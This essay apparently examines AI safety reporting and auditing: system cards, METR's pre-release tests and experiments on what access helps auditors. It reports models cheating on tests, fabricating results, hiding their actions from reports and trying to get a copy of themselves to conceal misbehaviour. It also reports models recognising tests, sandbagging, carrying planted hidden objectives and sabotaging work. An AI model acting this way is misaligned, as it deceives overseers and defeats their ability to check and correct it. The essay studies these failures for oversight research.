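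The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester catches only half of them, the highest failure rate compatible with 300 clean trials doubles to about 2%. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and checked the results with an automated monitor. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 tasks, none of it in the most severe category, compared with 73 tasks for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the monitor judged the model partly by its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. OpenAI's other behaviour tests also favour Astra, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

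"Similar uses" is the hardest condition to meet, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve extremely difficult hacking problems while an easier but forbidden target was available. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested similar restraint in a simulated hacking exercise in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra acted outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions more clearly ruled this out, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs.

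OpenAI published both results, and it warns that the zero in its own test is limited evidence about other tasks. On 9 September, six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of these limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a much shorter page that more people probably read, also says Astra is "better aligned" but leaves out the card's sentence about the limits of the alignment tests. The overview does include some bad news, disclosing that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

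### STREAM and audit cards

Two proposals from 2025 would make it easier to see how a developer reached its conclusions. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the danger that the test relates to, and the results that would rule it in or out
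- the questions and how the developer scored the answers
- the version of the model and the elicitation methods
- the scores, with their uncertainty
- the performance of humans, or another comparison
- the conclusions, including what evidence would have changed them

A developer can leave out dangerous details if it shows them to an independent outsider who vouches for them in the report.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Of these, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and eight were fully met in at least one. But the best-reported single test at least partly met only 11 criteria in each of the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, and only five in Google DeepMind's. The companies could therefore improve their reporting a lot by adopting each other's practices.

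None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The companies gave no sample questions, did not fully describe their elicitation, and did not specify concretely what results would have changed their conclusions. Before publishing, Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the three companies' safety teams and considered their objections. The industry as a whole was probably doing worse, because the reports they chose were among the most detailed available and some other companies had published no report at all on their main models.

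By this measure, GPT-6 Astra's card is better than the 2025 reports but still incomplete. OpenAI gives a threshold for each biology test but does not explain how it combines the results. It rated Astra High because the model scored above the threshold on three of the four tests for that level, and not Critical because it did so on none of the four tests for Critical. OpenAI does not say what it would have concluded from one or two. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may need to weigh the evidence as a whole, and ask only that it publish beforehand an example set of results that would count as a warning.

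*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people doing the testing. An audit card would identify the testers and describe what they examined and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the testers would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues compared this template with 20 reports on leading AI models, some by developers and some by outside testers. Only three gave details of how the organisation chose the testers, any conflicts of interest or the contract, and these details tended to be about the people who supplied human scores for comparison. Seven specified the testers' access, computing power or time. None stated what change to the model would make its findings obsolete. This matters because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI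 released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

Both proposals grade the report, not the testing. Under the audit card scheme, a developer that states that nobody reviewed its work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item. This disclosure is useful because readers can then discount the work. But a company could meet every reporting criterion with a weak test, just as the forensic laboratories could comply with ASB 018 using small and easy samples. Thorough reporting also takes time from testers who are already short of it. SecureBio, for example, had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra, according to NPR.

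### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's own safety tests can stop a release, though critics of system cards could reasonably suspect that they never do. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model did not accurately disclose its actions. It had improved in other ways, and Jain said it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

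OpenAI's internal tests found a fault in a flagship model, and the company gave up a planned release because of it. This is good evidence that the tests can influence the company's decisions. A reported fail is also more believable than a reported pass, because developers have a strong commercial reason to avoid failing.

OpenAI's decision is still only one case, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny at the time. The article recounts that, since July, the company's models had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face and an Australian health database. With less scrutiny, the same tests might not have stopped the release.

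The public also learned little about the tests. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the press report did not name them. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds close to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and the new model may well have had a milder form of it. But Jain had described the standard without giving numbers, so outsiders cannot tell from that description whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it or OpenAI lowered it.

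## METR's tests of OpenAI models before release

OpenAI also lets some outside groups test its models before release, including METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in 2023. METR says in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its reports usually explain what METR received, what it accepted without checking and who could stop it from publishing. OpenAI gave METR far more access in June 2026 than in 2023, but by then METR could no longer reliably quantify the newest model's abilities.

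### The time horizon

METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need only minutes for each.

To establish how long the tasks take, METR mostly relies on contractors who complete them. The set that METR used in November 2025 had 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. The model attempts them all, and METR fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form:

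chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the time horizon (the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%), and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of around 30 minutes. Those two points imply that *b* is about 0.8 and that the model would complete roughly 30% of eight-hour tasks.

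The method needs some tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a set take 16 hours and *b* is 0.8. A model that completes 40% of those tasks has a time horizon of about 10 hours, and one that completes 90% has a time horizon of about 250 hours. A few results on the hardest tasks can therefore change the estimate greatly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and that a METR researcher warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised set of tasks that January but acknowledged that even the new set had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

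Some critics reject the time horizon altogether. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few penalize mistakes. METR agrees that AI agents generally do better on its tasks than in messier real work, so it treats the time horizon as a rough upper bound on real-world ability. Unrealistic tasks are therefore a bigger problem for forecasts of job losses than for safety testing, where overestimating a model's ability is safer than underestimating it. But the time horizon is an upper bound only if the model performed as well as it could in the test.

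### Access from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In 2023 METR was still part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4, but not the final one, and did not let it train the model further. METR later wrote that this was not an audit. A confidentiality agreement covered all the work, METR had no right to share its findings with outsiders, and nobody had formally agreed that they would affect the release. METR's public statement made it harder for OpenAI to present the work as an audit.

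The next tests were short. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and evaluators have disclosed. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven days with an earlier version of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. For o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, OpenAI reported a testing period of 15 days, while METR reported three weeks.

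METR wrote that it had tested o3 and o4-mini in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. It expected the models to score higher with more effort to draw out their abilities, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR also wrote that testing a model's capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risk.

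OpenAI supplied more than the model itself for the next three tests.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's report | 7 August 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 26 June 2026 |
| Testing time | Three weeks | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Version | Early versions, from 10 July | Early versions, from 4 November | Final version and a "railfree" one |
| Model's reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes, unedited |
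| Internal information | Answers to a checklist | Assurances and confidential details | Answers to a questionnaire and reports of internal incidents |
| OpenAI reviewed the report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time horizon | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 42 min | No robust figure |
| Conclusion | Severe risk unlikely | Low risk | Not far beyond other leading models |

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the GPT-5 evaluation as a big step forward. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, which METR could not have determined from scores alone.

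METR assessed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it extrapolated from OpenAI's past progress and estimated a worst-case time horizon of about 13 hours by April 2026. METR thought that most such projections would give less than 20 hours, and that even 20 hours would fall short of what either danger required. It acknowledged that a sudden breakthrough could make the forecast wrong.

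The argument also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. Such assurances are still useful, because a company that knows of a better way to elicit the model's abilities must either reveal it or make a false statement. But the test would probably not have exposed a false assurance.

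### OpenAI's right to review the reports

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under these contracts, testers must submit their work for written approval, and the outputs of an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information.

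METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review its GPT-5.6 Sol report only for confidential material. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. OpenAI describes its reviews as covering factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gives the company more room to object. METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

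METR can still publish anything that depends only on public information, so OpenAI could not permanently hide a fault that METR could reproduce after release. But OpenAI could hide a fault that appears only in the model's unedited reasoning or in internal incident reports. The deeper access made METR better at finding faults but gave OpenAI a veto over more of what METR found.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) began its usual test and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test or by using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to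 score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

OpenAI found similar behaviour. Its own system card acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to R&D World.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
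| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. In METR's same comparison for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success raised the estimate by only about 40%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. The upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, and METR had no tasks nearly that long.

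None of these treatments can establish whether the model could have done the tasks without cheating. If METR counts a cheated task as a failure, it assumes that the model could not. If it counts the task as a success, it credits the model with software engineering ability when the model may have shown only that it could find the answers. Excluding the cheated tasks left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

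The standard method is right for someone who wants to buy finished work, since a cheated task isn't finished. It is less suitable for ruling out danger, because a low score could result from cheating as much as from a lack of ability. METR's November argument doesn't help rule out danger either, since the 11.3-hour estimate is below the 20 hours METR discussed and the other two estimates are far above it.

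METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. In place of its own measurement, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion was probably right, although the later evidence for it also comes from OpenAI. Five months later, the company rated the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as High in this area, one level below Critical, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it calling Astra the first model it had released at that level.

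METR found it encouraging that OpenAI had noticed serious incidents during internal use and told METR about them. These included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that a company able to catch such incidents would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This is only partly convincing, because a company that catches clumsy concealment may still miss skilful concealment. METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It added that testing before release cannot settle this without deep access to the company's internal systems.

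### Models that recognise a test

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment. A model that recognizes it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, can behave better as a result. It can also deliberately hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

The problem seems to be growing. In a study listed in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, Uzay Girit and two colleagues had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Such a model could show its full ability on tests of skill and behave impeccably on tests of honesty. OpenAI reported the same month that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

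Testers can look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* describes a small experiment with a model that added type hints (labels in computer code) when it believed it was being tested. The experimenter regenerated responses until the reasoning no longer mentioned a test, and the model still added type hints around half the time. The setting was simple and the habit artificial, so the figure may not apply elsewhere, but in this experiment the lack of any mention of a test was poor evidence that the model was unaware of being tested.

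#### Transluce's experiment

In August 2026 Transluce published an experiment on a related ability it calls user awareness, which is a model's recognition of the person it is talking to. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models the same tasks while changing only the apparent user. They used Claude Code, a programming tool that already gives the model the logged-in user's email address, and added a note with the user's name and work.

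They compared 280 identities in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, especially safety researchers
- invented people with the same employers as the well-known ones
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, as the baseline

The models were given 100 items for each kind of task. They stated their confidence that they would follow through on a decision in an ethical dilemma, estimated their chance of solving hard problems, graded an assistant's answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all of these tasks.

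The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence in following through fell by 1.4 percentage points and its estimated chance of solving hard problems fell by 1.5 points. Its grades fell by 0.11 on a ten-point scale.

Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned before answering rose by 25 percentage points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they accounted for eight of the ten with the largest overall effects.

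Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* summarises the result as a difference in how models treat employees of AI labs, which is true but a little too broad. The invented employees shifted Claude's answers in the same direction, but by less, so working for an AI lab seems to matter somewhat, and being a safety researcher the model recognises seems to matter more.

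The effect also appeared in other companies' models. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, including OpenAI's GPT models. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, 16 of them significantly. In a full repeat on GLM-5.2, safety researchers again accounted for most of the largest effects, but Askell ranked only 45th.

These shifts would rarely change the outcome of an evaluation. The confidence questions also measured what the models predicted about themselves, which may differ from what they would do. Zhong and colleagues do not consider the behaviour obviously harmful so far. It is still awkward for an organisation like METR, whose staff a model might recognise. A test with invented names would not show how the model treats real ones.

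Reading the model's reasoning would not help much. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning traces. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their answers still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a recent model, was an exception at 63%. The unedited reasoning that OpenAI now gives METR may therefore be less useful for detecting awareness than it would have been with older models.

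### Sampling real use or designing tests

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and need to sample what a model does when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote its study, objected that sampling real interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

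Sampling and designed tests suit different kinds of fault. Sampling works well for faults that appear fairly often in ordinary use, such as cheating on programming tasks, and it avoids the artificial settings that let a model recognise a test. It works badly for rare faults and for abilities that no user has yet tried to draw out. If nobody in the sample asked for help with a pathogen, the sample can't show whether the model would give it. A designed test can check this before a criminal tries it, but the model may recognise the test.

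Designed tests are also more practical before release, because the model has no public users to sample yet. The company's own staff may have used it for weeks, though, and OpenAI found the incidents it reported to METR by monitoring that internal use. If outside evaluators could sample those records, they could compare how often the model cheats in real work and in tests. A large gap would suggest that the tests were too easy for the model to recognise. But if the company picked the records, the evaluators would again be relying on evidence supplied by the developer.

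### Reporting that a measurement failed

METR could have followed its standard method and published only the 11.3-hour figure. That would have surprised nobody, since the figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out. Readers would have had a precise number without knowing how much it depended on a scoring rule.

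METR published all three estimates and endorsed none, which showed readers that its tasks could no longer put bounds on the model's ability, that the model cheated unusually often, and that the conclusion about risk was based on other evidence. An audit done for show would have reported a pass and left all of this out. An inconclusive result is informative as long as nobody mistakes it for a pass, and METR's report made that mistake difficult.

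METR's list of evaluation reports includes no OpenAI model after GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR has since worked on OpenAI's premises on a separate investigation. Its next report on a single model, in September 2026, covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and published the results on 5 November. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most convincing on how much of the speedup was due to AI. METR admitted that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

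On 20 November METR updated its time-horizon work with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks can reveal more of what models cannot do, but people have to judge some of the answers, which is slower than automatic scoring and leaves more room for disagreement. Measurement is still difficult, and the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

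## Experiments on what access, data and computing power give an auditor

As METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol showed, more access doesn't guarantee a more informative audit. To measure how much access helps, researchers need to know which faults an auditor missed. Several groups have therefore planted a fault in a model, or built models whose faults they can measure exactly, and then checked what an auditor found.

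### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their best argument is that black-box testing can prove a fault exists, by producing an input that triggers it, but finding nothing is weak evidence that the model has no faults. An auditor who can look inside the model has another source of evidence.

One example is a chatbot that might pander to its users' political views. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can also train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't encode the difference and so can't be adapting to it. The classifier might just be too weak, but the auditor can try stronger ones.

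Further training can also bring back dangerous abilities that the developer only suppressed. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests in advance can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

Cathy O'Neil, whose consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, replied in February 2024 with *Black box auditing is fine* on her blog, mathbabe. She argued that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out why is a job for the engineers who fix it. An auditor who did both, she wrote, would have a reason to report only fixable problems. O'Neil also rejected the claim that black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter. She collects all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. If it consistently treats Black patients worse, for example, she has found the harm, whatever the model's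 internals look like.

This argument is strong for systems that have already made thousands of decisions, but it doesn't help with a model nobody has used yet, or with a failure so rare that the records may not contain it. O'Neil's method also requires more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because somebody has to hand over the records. She writes that some companies give her the data and others follow her instructions. In both cases the auditor depends on the company's honesty unless she has some way to check.

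Companies resist deeper access partly because their models could leak. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could run their tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or work on site at the company's offices, much like nuclear inspectors. If so, the main question is how much more an auditor would learn from deeper access, which experiments can help answer.

### Searching for a planted fault

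In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere ran an auditing game, in which auditors looked for an objective that the researchers had planted in a language model. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers, and reward models have flaws. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Marks and colleagues trained their language model to exploit such flaws, for example by adding film recommendations or needless decimal places to its answers. They also trained it to hide this.

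Four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered the objective. The team that failed had only API access, meaning it could query the model through an ordinary software connection. Goyal and colleagues contrast that team with one that had the model's weights and training data and succeeded.

This result supports Casper and colleagues, but only one team had black-box access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The comparison also doesn't show whether access to the weights or to the training data mattered more.

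Black-box methods also had some success. When Marks and colleagues had the model continue a text about the assistant's strange behaviour, it revealed something about the reward model's flaws in 11.4% of samples. Having it write the user's next message worked in 1.2% of samples. At the higher rate, an auditor who took 20 independent samples would have had a 91% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer, but would still have had to recognise it.

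Both tricks almost always failed on the copy that Sheshadri and colleagues built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, after they trained it to conceal its objective. They found an internal feature, a pattern in the activations, that became active when the model exploited a flaw. A black-box auditor could not have seen that feature. But the researchers already knew what to look for, and they did not run a game to test whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

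#### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive and can audit a given model only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could repeat the exercise thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess, which made 56 models. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if another AI system judged at least one guess correct.

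With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI system to write many varied fragments of text, which the target model continued outside the usual chat format.

Tools that used the model's activations did worse. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more thoroughly against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

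O'Neil could fairly cite this result, but the models' internals often contained a clue that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool for reading its activations showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, and the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A more skilled auditor might have worked out that the model was cheating. The best black-box tools also needed more access than a chat window gives, which a company could refuse to provide. None of the tools gave the agent the model's training data, which the successful team in the 2025 game had.

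On the hardest quarter of the models, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools. An auditor with that success rate would miss the behaviour nearly four times in five. AuditBench also does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

#### Saboteurs at Anthropic

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also included harmless models. They prepared five versions of a Claude model and trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. An automated agent put the models through about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

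The agent identified only one of the three on its own. It had correctly flagged individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of conversations. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. He and the agent had the same access, and the difference came from the time a skilled person spent reading.

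Bowman still missed a very simple test. When prompted with only the words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour or recognise tests, so the game gives little assurance about a model that does either. He also had the advantage of inside knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which few outside auditors have.

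### Trading access for data and computing power

These games compare a few kinds of access and leave the auditor's other resources mostly fixed. In November 2026 Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, number of queries, and computing power together.

Their auditor is a probe, a small neural network that learns to do one audit task from whatever information its level of access provides. Its size stands in for computing power. For each task, they

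1. choose something to measure whose true value they know
2. train a probe for every combination of access, queries and size
3. test each probe on cases it has not seen, repeating the whole process 64 times with different random choices
4. draw curves through the combinations that do equally well, like contour lines on a map.

If a curve connects high access and few queries with low access and many queries, an auditor can make up for lower access with more queries. Otherwise, no number of extra queries will be enough.

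The probe's access increases in steps. At the lowest level it receives only the model's answer. Next it receives the numerical score behind a yes-or-no answer, or the probabilities a language model gave to its words. It then receives the neural network's hidden layers (the layers of computation between its input and output) one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. Each step adds a block to the probe, so a probe with more access is also larger, though size made little difference in the two tasks where access mattered most.

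#### Fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimates how differently a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups:

fairness gap = | share of group 1 that gets a yes − share of group 2 that gets a yes |

The vertical bars mean that the sign doesn't matter. New York City's impact ratio compares similar rates by dividing them.

The probe had between 4 and 100 queries, split equally between the groups. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Adding access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points. Larger probes also helped, especially when they had many answers to learn from.

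The fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so the answers already contain everything the auditor needs. The difficulty is that a small sample gives an unreliable average. If about half of each group gets a yes, and an auditor simply compares the two shares after *n* queries, then

typical error ≈ 1/√*n*

This is 50 percentage points for 4 queries, 10 points for 100 and 1 point for 10,000. The probes could do better with few queries because they had learned from other classifiers which gaps were likely. But internals mostly add detail about people the auditor has already asked about, while each new query adds information about another person.

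O'Neil is right on this kind of question. An auditor with 10,000 genuine decisions and no view of the model's internals is in a much better position than one with full access and 100 queries. However, the calculation assumes that the company reports what its model really decided.

#### Falsified answers

The second task drops that assumption. When the auditor sends a query, a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to change the answer from yes to no or from no to yes. The probe has to distinguish these falsified responses from honest ones.

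Goyal and colleagues measure the probe's success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.50.

A probe that saw only the reported yes or no scored about 0.50, however many queries it had and however large it was. To see why, suppose that a share *h* of all the classifiers would honestly answer yes to some query. Half the responses in the experiment are honest and half are flipped, so

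chance that a reported yes is false = 1 − *h*

Each classifier had learned a different, randomly generated task, so *h* was presumably near one half for most queries. In that case, a reported yes was about as likely to be false as true. To do better, the probe would have needed to infer how each unfamiliar classifier behaved, which is what the developer was lying about.

Each further level of access changed the average AUROC as follows:

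| What the probe also sees | Gain in average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The score behind the yes or no | 0.08 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.06 |
| The middle hidden layer | Almost none |
| The hidden layer nearest the input | 0.05 |

The layer nearest the input probably helps because the network computes it directly from the input, so it retains details that later layers discard. If the developer ran a different input, those details don't match the query. The gains bring the average to only about 0.69, but this includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which stayed close to chance at every level. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

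The score was uninformative only because the simulated developer in the main experiment picked a substitute input about which the model was similarly confident. Goyal and colleagues also tried a cruder cheat that used the nearest input with the opposite answer. Such inputs tend to lie close to the model's dividing line between yes and no, so their scores were near zero, and a probe given the score caught almost all of them.

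The chance result also depends on the auditor having no idea what the right answer should be. If 95% of honest lending models would accept an applicant, then by the same reasoning a reported refusal is 95% likely to be false. Auditors of real lending or hiring software usually have some such knowledge, so a yes or no alone can give them more information than it gave the probe.

An auditor who held the model's weights could run the query and compare the answers, provided the weights were those of the model in use. Goyal and colleagues did not test that level of access. In their experiments, the developer gives the auditor real activations from the wrong input. A developer who could invent plausible activations would be harder to catch.

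The classifiers in these first two tasks are also tiny. Each takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 parameters, while the largest fairness probes had blocks of about 200,000 parameters. An auditor of a leading language model, by contrast, has tools much smaller than the model. The probes had also trained on more than 1,000 other classifiers with known faults, and nobody has such a collection of leading AI models. The experiments therefore show which information is useful for each task, but a regulator can't use them to work out how many queries or how much computing power a real audit needs.

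#### Lies by language models

The third task uses four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instructions, and classifies the reply as a lie or not.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes:

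| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The probe scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.90). Further hidden layers added very little, and a probe 25 times as large gained at most 0.035.

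The averages hide a difference between the models. On Mistral, the smallest of the four, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers (0.88) beat 100 transcripts with one hidden layer (0.85). If regulators based a rule about access on one model, the rule might therefore be wrong for another.

The comparison also makes black-box auditing look weaker than it is. The probe received the text only as a compressed count of its words and word fragments, so it could not follow a sentence or look anything up. In one of the study's examples, Llama says that Bishkek is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. A person with an atlas would catch that lie without access to the model's activations. Internals matter more when the auditor cannot check the truth, for instance when a model lies about what it knows.

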